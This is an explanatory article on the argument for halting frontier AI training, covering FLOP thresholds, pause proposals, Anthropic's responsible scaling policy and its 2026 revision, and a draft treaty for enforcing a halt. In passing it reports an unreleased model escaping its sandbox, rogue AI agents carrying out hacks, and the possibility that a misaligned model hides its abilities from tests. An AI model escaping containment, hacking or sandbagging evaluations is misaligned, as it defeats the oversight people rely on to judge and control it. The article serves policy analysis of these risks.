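# The view that only a halt to frontier AI training is adequate

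## What pause advocates want stopped, and why they aim at training

Some campaigners and researchers believe that the danger from advanced AI arises when companies train the strongest models, not when they release them. They therefore argue that rules about release come too late and that only a halt to the largest training runs is adequate.

### Training, deployment and the size of a run

A frontier AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and a training run is the computation that sets them. The developer starts with random values and feeds in data, which for a language model means text split into short pieces called tokens. The model predicts each next token, and software measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of tokens of this pre-training, the model can write, translate and program.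 Developers usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Deployment means putting the trained model to use. The parameters now stay fixed, and the computation that turns a question into an answer is called inference. The developer's staff often use a model before it is released to the public, and a rule that covers only public release does not apply to this "internal deployment".

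A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in the spring of 2023, when calls for a pause first drew wide attention, but it is now far behind the frontier.

Anyone who wants to stop only the largest runs needs a measure of size. The usual one is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, counted in FLOP. For language models a common estimate is:

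FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six comes from adding up the operations each parameter takes part in for each token, about two (a multiplication and an addition) while the model makes its prediction and about four while the software works out the corrections. A model with 10¹¹ parameters that trains on 1.67 × 10¹³ tokens therefore uses 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.67 × 10¹³, or about 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above that same figure, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold for a frontier model ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

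A developer can calculate how much computation a training run will use before it begins, so a regulator can apply a FLOP limit in advance, which no test of a finished model allows. It is less clear how well FLOP tracks danger. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, wrote in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that most researchers regard total training computation as a good proxy for how powerful a model is. But it does little to predict whether a model will have any particular skill.

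### The argument for acting at training

The advocates seldom set their case out step by step, but four steps recur in their writing:

1. Capabilities appear during training, and nobody can predict them. In the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the open letter that began the public debate, the signatories objected to a race towards "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities".
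2. A model can do harm, or someone can steal it, before its developer releases it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in TIME in March 2023 that a sufficiently intelligent AI would not stay confined to computers for long.
3. Nobody can correct a failure with superintelligence (AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) after the fact. In Yudkowsky's words, "you do not get to learn from your mistakes, because you are dead".
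4. So the decision that matters is whether to train the model at all.

Evidence from current models supports much of the claim that capabilities are unpredictable. Developers can forecast fairly well how a model's average error will fall as training compute increases, but they are much worse at forecasting which abilities will result. That is enough for the argument, which assumes only that a dangerous ability can appear without warning.

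In 2023, advocates who warned that a model could cause harm before its release were mostly forecasting, but the evidence has shifted since then. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The early evidence on theft was weaker. *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* (Akhil, 2023) pointed to LLaMA, a Meta language model that leaked within days of its release. Meta had already given the model to outside researchers, so the leak is better evidence that nobody can recall a copied model than that outsiders can take one from inside a company.

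The claim about superintelligence is a forecast about systems that do not exist, and the only direct test would be to build one, which Yudkowsky wants to forbid. He supports the claim by comparing humanity's position to that of a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, a program far stronger than any human player. He also argues that people rarely get anything difficult right on the first critical try, and that AI researchers work to a lower standard than the builders of an ordinary road bridge. These arguments concern superintelligence, whereas the evidence about surprises and escapes comes from much weaker models. Yudkowsky connects the two by saying that the key thresholds may not be obvious, so a laboratory could cross one without noticing. If he is right, any run larger than the last might be fatal. But if developers can recognize a threshold in advance, they can train up to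 it and stop there, as several companies have promised to do.

Someone can accept all this and still reject the conclusion that only a halt to training is adequate. That conclusion follows only if nothing a developer does between starting a run and releasing the model, such as testing during training, tight security or confinement, lowers the risk enough.

Pause advocates also have a more practical reason to aim at training, which does not depend on any view about extinction. *4 Levels of AI Regulation*, by the campaign group PauseAI, ranks rules by how early they act in the making of an AI system. Rules on use depend on the good behaviour of potentially millions of users, and PauseAI rates their protection as very low. Rules on deployment act one step earlier, on the developer. Rules on training would bind the fewest people, because very few organisations can carry out a frontier training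 run, a point the Future of Life Institute also made in defence of its letter.

### Five demands compared

The best-known demand is the 2023 letter, which more than 30,000 people signed, including the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yudkowsky did not sign, and he explains why in his essay. PauseAI, which started in 2023, publishes a detailed proposal and revises it occasionally; the table uses the October 2024 version (PauseAI, 2024). The Future of Life Institute issued another demand in October 2025, the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon among its first signatories. Most recently, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause at a New York Times conference in November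 2026, according to Constantin's *DealBook AGI panel* (2026).

| Demand | Duration | What stops | What may continue | Condition for ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | At least six months | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All other AI research, and products already on sale | None formal; developers use the time to agree shared safety protocols |
| Yudkowsky in TIME, March 2023 | Indefinite | All large training runs, worldwide | Possibly AI trained only for biology; nothing for governments or militaries | None named |
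| PauseAI, October 2024 | No fixed date | General models above 10¹² parameters or 10²⁵ FLOP, or likely to exceed GPT-4 | Narrow systems, such as image recognition for cancer | A guarantee of safety, and democratic control |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | No fixed date | Development of superintelligence | Everything short of it | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support |
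| Hendrycks, as Constantin reported, November 2026 | Indefinite | The biggest training runs | Narrow models, and the sale of inference | No date set |

Only the 2023 letter calls for a pause in the ordinary sense of a stop with a planned end. Yudkowsky, PauseAI and Hendrycks all want large training runs stopped with no fixed end date, which is a halt even if they call it something else.

During the six-month pause, developers and independent experts were to write safety protocols together. Outside auditors would check compliance, and systems that followed the protocols would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and if the companies could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. The Institute admitted in the FAQs that the wider reforms would take longer than six months, and hoped that a pause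 would direct political will towards them. Its model was the Asilomar conference of 1975, where scientists who had halted certain experiments with recombinant DNA agreed rules for resuming them. The six-month limit is in some tension with the letter's general principle that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. That principle has no time limit, and six months might easily have passed without developers meeting it.

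The laboratories did not pause in 2023. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, had argued from the start that a moratorium was unrealistic unless governments enforced it, and that governments should not stop technologies they do not understand. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported his view along with that of the linguist Emily Bender, who rejected pause advocates' diagnosis. She argued that the harms of large models had always come from concentrated power, the reproduction of oppression, and damage to the information ecosystem and the natural one, not from AI that was "too powerful". Her objection is more fundamental than Ng's because it implies that a limit based on a model's capability is in the wrong place, and that systems well below it would go on doing damage.

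Yudkowsky objected that the letter asked for too little. He reasoned that researchers took more than sixty years to bring AI to its 2023 level, and that making superhuman AI safe, in the minimal sense that it does not kill everyone, could reasonably take at least half as long, which suggests a halt of thirty years or more. PauseAI would instead end the pause when it becomes possible to build provably safe AI. In *Mitigating pause failures*, the group acknowledges that a pause might never end and so deprive humanity of the benefits of AI, and it states this condition in advance to address that risk. No developer can offer such a proof for a large general model today. PauseAI also accepts that the problem of controlling these systems may be unsolvable, in which case its proposal becomes a permanent ban. A technical solution would not be enough by itself, because under the version of the proposal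 that PauseAI (2026) published in April, a large enough coalition of countries could veto the deployment of even a safe superhuman system, or object to the values its makers had instilled in it.

Setting numerical limits for a ban is awkward. Kahn noticed at the time that the 2023 letter left "powerful" undefined. PauseAI's proposal is far more specific. It would ban any general model that has more than 10¹² parameters, uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP in training, or is expected to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. By the estimate above, a model with 10¹² parameters reaches 10²⁵ FLOP after only 1.67 × 10¹² tokens, a tenth of the text in the earlier example, so the parameter limit matters by itself only for very large models with little training. The capability limit was the vaguest, and PauseAI (2025) replaced it with an expected score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional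 knowledge. GPT-4 scored about the same. Separately, an international agency would have to approve training runs above a much lower size, for which PauseAI suggests a billion parameters. Hobbyists can train models that small, so the approval scheme would cover many people whom nobody suspects of building a superintelligence.

Any fixed limit also loosens over time, because better methods reach the same capability with less computation. Yudkowsky therefore wants a compute ceiling, a legal maximum on training FLOP, that falls over the years. If, for example, improved methods halved the computation needed for a given capability every year, a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to drop to 10²⁴ within about three years and four months to hold capability constant. PauseAI expects the cost of training a potentially superintelligent model to fall eventually to a few thousand dollars or less, and suggests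 limits on publishing more efficient training algorithms and on improving chips. Those limits would extend the proposal well beyond a handful of giant training runs.

The 2025 statement avoids these numbers by prohibiting an outcome. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). What it would stop in practice depends on whether developers can predict which training run would produce a superintelligence. If they can, they may carry on with all the others. Otherwise, the prohibition is hard to apply without limiting large runs, which would bring the statement close to PauseAI's position. Many of its signatories may not have intended that.

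The advocates agree more about exceptions than their rhetoric suggests. Hendrycks would exempt narrow models such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, as well as voice models. Yudkowsky would consider exempting AI trained only on biology, provided it never learned to talk or plan, but he would drop the exception if it complicated matters at all. Both fear general ability, which protein models have little of.

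Inference is a harder case. Hendrycks would let companies keep selling it, and they could spend the pause making existing models more reliable and secure. Daniel Tan objected in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that PauseAI's strategy dates from a time when progress came from bigger training runs, while gains now come increasingly from letting a trained model compute for longer on each question. A limit on training would not stop that. This is a good objection to the idea that a training halt freezes capability, but a weaker objection to restricting training. Longer inference still needs a capable model, and developers teach models to use the extra time largely through reinforcement learning, which a well-drafted limit would count.

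### Who holds the strict claim

People who believe only a halt is adequate can still welcome weaker measures. Yudkowsky called the six-month moratorium "better than no moratorium" and an improvement on the margin, but in the same essay he dismissed the idea that it would fix the problem. He thinks an adequate policy has to be worldwide and indefinite, and backed by force if necessary. In a note added two days after the essay appeared, he said he did not expect governments to adopt his proposal. MIRI has since drafted a treaty to the same end.

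The Future of Life Institute's letter treats a pause as a means to agreement, after which training could continue under shared rules, so it does not make the strict claim that only a halt is adequate. Hendrycks used to favour narrow technical rules, but says that the companies blocked them for years, so that a "more blunt intervention" is now necessary. This is a judgement about politics, and it leaves open whether the narrow rules would have worked if the companies had let them pass.

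PauseAI's leaders describe the pause as "an instrument, not our end goal" in their 2026 strategy paper, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (da Rui and Fournes). They would back a better way to prevent catastrophe if one emerged. They campaign for a pause because they think it gains time more directly than any other measure now available, and because they think a movement needs one clear demand to rally behind rather than a hedged list of policies. PauseAI's proposal also includes milder measures, such as a ban on training with copyrighted material and criminal liability for developers when people use their models to commit crimes.

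PauseAI is stricter about who must take part. In its *Theory of Change*, the group says it expects no single company or country to pause, because the rewards for racing are too great, and da Rui and Fournes agree that a unilateral pause is no long-term answer. In 2026, however, two companies did stop some training by themselves. OpenAI paused frontier training efforts in August, as Heath reported. Anthropic then suspended some of its reinforcement learning (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*), and in November it put off pre-training its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). But the companies chose what to stop and for how long, and no treaty obliges them or their competitors to do it again.

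## Responsible scaling policies and the charge of safety-washing

Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy (RSP) in September 2023, three years before those pauses (Anthropic, 2023). In an RSP, a developer links dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it will have in place and promises to pause if the safeguards are missing. If developers kept such promises, there would be less need to halt every large run, because each company would stop as it approached dangerous capabilities. PauseAI expects that no company will hold back alone. Some critics called the policies safety-washing because they thought the documents did more for a company's reputation and its freedom to continue than for safety.

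### How the 2023 policy worked on paper

Anthropic based its policy on biosafety levels, the American standards that require laboratories to take stricter precautions with more dangerous pathogens. The policy sorted models by AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-1 covered plainly harmless systems, such as a chess program. ASL-2, where Anthropic placed its own Claude 2, covered models that might give some information about biological weapons but too unreliably to be of much use. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested whether it could begin to copy itself and operate alone. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly caused. It promised to define ASL-4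 before training any ASL-3 model.

Each level had deployment measures, which governed use by staff and customers, and containment measures, which governed possessing the model at all. Containment was needed because someone might steal a dangerous model, or it might escape during internal use. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to have security good enough that criminals and hacker groups would probably fail to steal the parameters and a state could steal them only at significant expense. In this respect the policy already set a condition on training, as pause advocates want a rule to do.

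A company can overshoot a threshold during a training run, so Anthropic built in a margin. It would test a model every three months, and also each time its effective compute had grown fourfold. (Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods, or roughly the amount that older methods would have needed to reach the same capability.) The tests were meant to trigger a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which real danger began. In the worst case, a model passes a test just below that warning level, and the next test comes at four times as much effective compute, about two-thirds of the danger level. That test triggers the warning, and training can continue safely while staff finish the evaluation.

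After a warning, Anthropic would follow these steps:

1. If the next level's containment measures were ready, switch them on and carry on training.
2. If they were not, pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious.
3. If it had been, write new tests, update the policy and resume.
4. If the model really was close to the next level, keep training stopped until the level had a definition and its containment measures were in place.
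5. If the model had already passed the level, lock down the parameters at once and consider deleting them.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Its board would have to approve any change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors. The one exception was that Anthropic might loosen the restrictions, in consultation with governments, if, say, a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

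### The case for a conditional pause

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft the policy and had earlier spent three years at MIRI, argued in 2023 that policies like this one were the workable form of a pause. He reasoned that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some condition in mind for ending it, and should press companies and governments to write that condition into their scaling policies. Someone with no such condition wants a stop, which he sympathized with but thought unrealistic. He expected companies to accept scaling policies more readily than a stop, because a promise about future models costs them only profits they do not yet have, while stopping now would cost them current revenue. Once most of the industry had agreed, he thought, governments would find it easier to compel the rest.

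He thought testers could reliably measure what a model could do, as long as they fine-tuned it (trained it a little further) to bring out its abilities. But nobody yet knew what evidence would show that a model capable of taking over was safe. He wanted the policies to leave an explicit gap at that level, so that a company that reached it would have to wait until researchers understood how its models worked internally well enough to rule out deception. If that research never succeeded, the halt would be indefinite.

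Holden Karnofsky, who had worked on responsible scaling policies with the testing organisation METR (formerly ARC Evals), disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI. His view of the danger was close to the pause advocates'. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, or something about as bad, between 10% and 90% if developers built such systems soon, and he said that if it were up to him the world would pause. He worried about a half-hearted pause, such as an executive order that the next president reverses after chips and algorithms have kept improving. A conditional policy had the advantage that people could support it even if they thought the danger remote or manageable, or cared more about keeping the United States ahead.

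Neither man offered the policies as a replacement for law. Anthropic had drawn on Paul Christiano's work on the framework. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, he wrote that voluntary commitments would probably never be universal or have adequate oversight. He defended the policies because they made a pause more likely if a company could not put its protective measures in place quickly enough.

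### What the critics objected to

Nate Soares, in MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), rated Anthropic's policy the best of six that companies had submitted to the British government, but gave all six companies an F. He welcomed the naming of conditions for a pause as a first step. But he objected that the companies would scale up by default, and he wanted them to stay where they were unless they really needed to go further. Akash Wasil, another critic, said that the laboratories had refused any arrangement that would require them to show that scaling was safe.

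One reply to Wasil was that a good policy does put this burden on the company, which must test its model and argue from the results that the model is not dangerous. This reply is reasonable for a weak model, which fails the tests because it cannot do the tasks. Near a threshold the results are harder to interpret, which gives a company that may continue until the tests prove danger an advantage over one that must stop until it has proof of safety.

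The company also sets the thresholds and assesses its own compliance. Soares had proposed that panels of independent actuaries assess the risk instead. In an exchange with Hubinger, one commenter argued that the ASL-3 security measures were a checklist that Anthropic could complete whenever it chose, so they would never force it to stop. Hubinger conceded that this was a relatively weak commitment to pause, but insisted that the order mattered, because the security had to come before the model. Anthropic's later conduct partly supports the commenter. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and, according to its own version history (Anthropic, 2026), amended a footnote that month so that the security standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The company called this a minor revision, but insiders are an obvious route for theft, and leaving them out made the standard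 easier to meet.

Anthropic admitted from the start that its tests could miss capabilities. It wrote in 2023 that nobody could put a true upper limit on what a model can do, and that a misaligned ASL-4 model might know enough to hide its abilities. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, and that in one domain it had not designed them around the sixfold margin. It also had no method for predicting the size of that margin with confidence. If the true margin were threefold, a model that passed just below the trigger could scale up fourfold before its next test, which would put it a third beyond the danger point. Anthropic judged the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale.

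The charge of "safety-washing" came from people who were more worried about politics than tests. Conjecture, a London AI company whose leaders opposed the race to build general AI, applied the word to the race as a whole. It accused people who privately wanted a stop of keeping quiet to gain influence, and said their silence had helped the laboratories look safe. A commenter on Christiano's essay applied the word to Anthropic's policy, arguing that it let the company keep scaling as long as its own staff and trustees saw no catastrophe coming. Simeon Campos, a specialist in AI risk management, thought the word "responsible" in the policies' name misled policymakers if even a 1% risk of catastrophe remained, and suggested calling them voluntary safety commitments. Soares did not use the word "safety-washing", but he credited Anthropic and OpenAI with little more than lip service to the right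 priorities.

Wasil argued that a weak policy could do harm. The British government wanted something to show its voters, and accepting a mild scheme from companies might end the chance of a strict one. Karnofsky answered that company policies would serve as a minimum for regulation wherever the political support existed. California, New York and the European Union have since required frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and Anthropic (2026) counts this among its policy's successes. But Karnofsky acknowledged in 2026 that no government had come close to requiring ambitious safeguards, or a pause under set conditions. Lawmakers adopted the policies' documentation requirements but not their conditions for stopping a training run. They might have done no more without the companies' example, so this does not prove Wasil right, but it falls well short of the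 hope that voluntary commitments would become law.

PauseAI's own proposal is conditional too, since it would let training resume once developers could guarantee safety under democratic control. It disagrees with Hubinger about what should happen while nobody knows whether the next model is safe. PauseAI would keep large runs stopped, let an international agency decide when they could resume, and have governments enforce the decision. Under Anthropic's policy, runs continue until there is a warning, the company makes the decision, and it risks mostly its reputation if it breaks its word. A commenter who defended the Future of Life Institute's letter pointed out that a company that pauses until it feels safe is under the same competitive pressure to resume as it was to scale up in the first place.

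### February 2026: the promise goes

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company to having safeguards that kept the risk acceptable before it trained or deployed any model that could cause a catastrophe. Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February and removed this promise. Anthropic gave competitive pressure as the main reason. The new version moved the more demanding safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it could not commit to following on its own.

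| Version | When Anthropic must stop or delay | When it may continue |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | A model nears the next safety level and the containment measures are not ready | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly |
| 2.0 to 2.2, October 2024 to May 2025 | A model could cause catastrophic harm and adequate safeguards are missing | A competitor passes the threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards |
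| 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic clearly leads and cannot argue strongly that the risk is contained; or all its close competitors can, and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs | All other cases, including a close race with a careless competitor |

The new duties to delay also apply only to "highly capable" models, such as one that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in a single year. One of these duties applies only while Anthropic holds the lead. The policy therefore lets Anthropic continue in a tight race where at least one competitor takes few precautions. This is the case that worries pause advocates most, and Anthropic itself considered it likely.

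The AI governance researchers Williams and Freund noted in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the escape clause in version 2 had already made every commitment conditional in principle. Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors did not match them, whereas it now starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors adopt strict ones or if it is well ahead. Williams and Freund thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. But they had doubted that it would ever pause, and on balance they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

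Anthropic gave other reasons besides competition. The thresholds had proved blurred. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had moved slowly. Some safeguards for the higher levels were beyond any single company's ability, and the research organisation RAND had described the strictest standard for protecting model parameters as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher levels loosely enough to guarantee compliance, but said it had rejected this as against the spirit of the policy.

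Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025, led the rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year. By his account, the old promise had begun to distort the company's judgement. If staff declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, Anthropic would have had to slow down or stop by itself, which would have hurt it badly, so they were under enormous pressure to find that it had not. He did not think they had made any unreasonable calls. Still, his account supports, from inside the company, what critics had said in 2023 about developers judging themselves. Karnofsky's remedy was to remove the penalty for an unwelcome finding, whereas the critics would have kept the penalty and had someone else make the judgement.

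He also said that a unilateral pause had never been a core aim of such policies, and that Anthropic was to blame for giving people the impression of a binding promise. That impression was natural, because in 2023 the company told the British government, in Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, that it was adopting the policy unilaterally and that the commitment to pause was perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. In 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the matter closely concluded that Anthropic had broken its word.

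The main fact for the argument about a halt is how easily Anthropic dropped its promise. The board approved the change unanimously, and nobody outside the company could veto it. Anthropic also acted before it reached the levels it doubted it could meet, so the promise was never tested where keeping it would have been hardest. This is strong evidence against relying on a voluntary pledge to stop a company in a close race, but weak evidence that Anthropic never meant the pledge. People who had sincerely made it in 2023 might well have dropped it once they saw what keeping it would require. To meet its own ASL-3 standard, the company also built better filters against weapons-related requests, and it kept them. PauseAI's prediction is about incentives, so it does not depend on bad faith.

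Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. In version 3.1, the company had made clear that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Later in the year it did so, suspending some reinforcement learning and postponing its next pre-training run. It also delayed a model's release by six weeks, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

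Anthropic is known to have paused more in the months after it gave up the promise than while the promise stood. The suspension of training followed hacks by rogue AI agents, which suggests that a visible incident influenced the company more than a threshold written years earlier. The release delay does not seem to have frightened investors, since *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose on the news. But six weeks is a very small test of what a company would sacrifice, and a delay that raises the share price is what someone who suspects safety-washing would expect to see.

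### Other companies' limits on training

Williams and Freund counted eleven other companies with frameworks similar to Anthropic's. Most of these companies' promises concern security and release, and few concern training. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, allowed the company either to put development on hold or to respond with additional protocols if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, required adequate safeguards only before deployment at the "High" level, but also during development at the "Critical" level, which covered unprecedented routes to severe harm. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, an exception much like the one Anthropic had written into its policy six months earlier.

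## Whether a halt on training could be enforced

If companies drop their promises under competitive pressure, only governments can keep a halt in place, and each government would need to know that the others were not cheating. MIRI has drafted a treaty to address this. The institute, founded in 2000, spent most of its history doing mathematical research on how to make advanced AI safe. Its leaders came to think that this work was very unlikely to succeed in time, and in January 2024 they announced that they would prioritize policy and public communication.

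MIRI's 2025 research agenda, by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, distinguishes an "off switch" from a halt. The off switch is the laws, institutions and monitoring equipment that would let governments stop dangerous AI development, and a halt is what happens when they use it. Governments that disagree about the danger could therefore build the off switch together and argue later about when to use it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would both create the off switch and impose a halt.

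### The draft treaty

The United States and China would lead the coalition, because most frontier development takes place there. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, someone elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years, so Scher and colleagues want nearly every other state to join. The two governments would form an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. A technical body under the Council would work out the detailed rules. In an emergency, its director could change a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

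The draft's main limits are in FLOP and in H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip that serves as the unit for measuring clusters.

| Limit | Rule | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Larger runs need approval and monitoring | Models of this size have seemed harmless so far, and hobbyists would not pass the limit by accident |
| 10²³ FLOP | No larger run to modify an existing model | Between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many are public, so nobody can prevent their use, but governments can prevent large changes to them |
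| 10²⁴ FLOP | No larger training run of any kind | This is slightly below models near the 2025 frontier, such as the Chinese DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10²⁴, and leaves some room for better methods |
| 16 H100s, or chips of equal power | Larger clusters must be in declared, monitored facilities | They cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own so many |

Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly than use FLOP as a proxy, and they describe their FLOP limits as best guesses. Their ceiling is a tenth of PauseAI's, and GPT-4's training would have exceeded it. Governments have previously agreed to limits below what they already had. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships.

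A developer who wanted to train a model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would first have to show the technical body all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors, physically present, would then both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only training methods from an approved list. During the run, the technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a stop if the model's abilities or behaviour looked worrying.

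Most of the enforcement depends on chips, which are easier to count than software. Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit, bring it into a declared facility and file a register, which it would then update every 90 days. New chips are fairly easy to track because Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

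Inspectors would also have to distinguish training from inference. With 2025 methods, training requires chips to exchange data much faster than inference does, so slow network cables could prevent training while still allowing inference. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the work an operator had declared. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Monitoring equipment built into the chips could eventually replace many inspections, but Scher and colleagues think a version that could resist a capable state is two to five years away.

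Hidden clusters are a harder problem. Intelligence agencies can probably find a site with 10,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100, but their limit is 16. To find small sites, they would rely on sales records, each country's police, and whistleblowers, to whom other members would offer asylum. A member could also request a challenge inspection, which gives inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours. But the Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory, which would look suspicious but leave the other country without proof.

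People could keep using existing models, including the versions of ChatGPT available when the treaty began. Work on self-driving cars, drug discovery and other narrow uses could continue, and the technical body could let such projects exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision.

A country accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. The Council could then demand closer monitoring, call for sanctions or make the country give up hardware. If everything else failed, a member could sabotage, seize or bomb the facility, as long as it stated its reasons publicly and stopped once the threat ended. The other members would promise not to retaliate. A country could leave the treaty with twelve months' notice, but it would have to surrender its large clusters first, and others could still attack it if it later tried to build a superintelligence.

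Yudkowsky had already argued more bluntly for force in his TIME essay, where he wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike and to run some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. Many readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. He later clarified that he meant conventional weapons and did not propose the first use of nuclear ones. The threat of an airstrike might well deter a small country, but it would be far less credible against the United States or China, the two countries a halt most depends on, because both have nuclear weapons.

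*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, wrote with Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and others, proposes a similar plan called a "Compute Pause Button". The plan takes most of its mechanisms from earlier MIRI research. It combines controls on trade and production with a chip registry and limits built into the hardware, such as a FLOP cap or a licence without which a chip stops working. Some of this hardware is not ready. The paper also suggests that experts meet regularly to update a ceiling, and lower it whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less computation than before.

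### Why the ceiling has to fall

If training methods become three times as efficient every year, a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP has to drop to a twenty-seventh of its size after three years to hold capability constant:

10²⁴ ÷ 3³ = 10²⁴ ÷ 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10²² FLOP

The rate is illustrative but close to a published estimate. Scher and colleagues use the same figure, which they take from Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). That paper found that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. Over that range, the ceiling after three years would have to be between about 7 × 10²¹ and 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The paper's data end in 2023, and progress may have sped up or slowed down since. The price of using a model is a poor measure of this progress, because it also falls when chips get cheaper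 or companies accept lower margins.

A lower ceiling would be easy to write into the treaty but much harder to police. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, which is why Scher and colleagues are willing to leave clusters of that size unmonitored. But if training efficiency tripled each year, after three years the same sixteen chips could match the capability of a present-day 10²⁴ model in 27 days. To bring that back up to two years, governments would have to lower the limit on unmonitored chips from sixteen to less than one. Eventually, ordinary consumer computers would be powerful enough to matter. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and they think it would be wrong to try.

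Some advocates of a halt conclude that governments must also ban or supervise research that would make general models much more capable or much cheaper to train, and research on more efficient AI chips. Progress can come in jumps that give inspectors no warning. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of ordinary progress.

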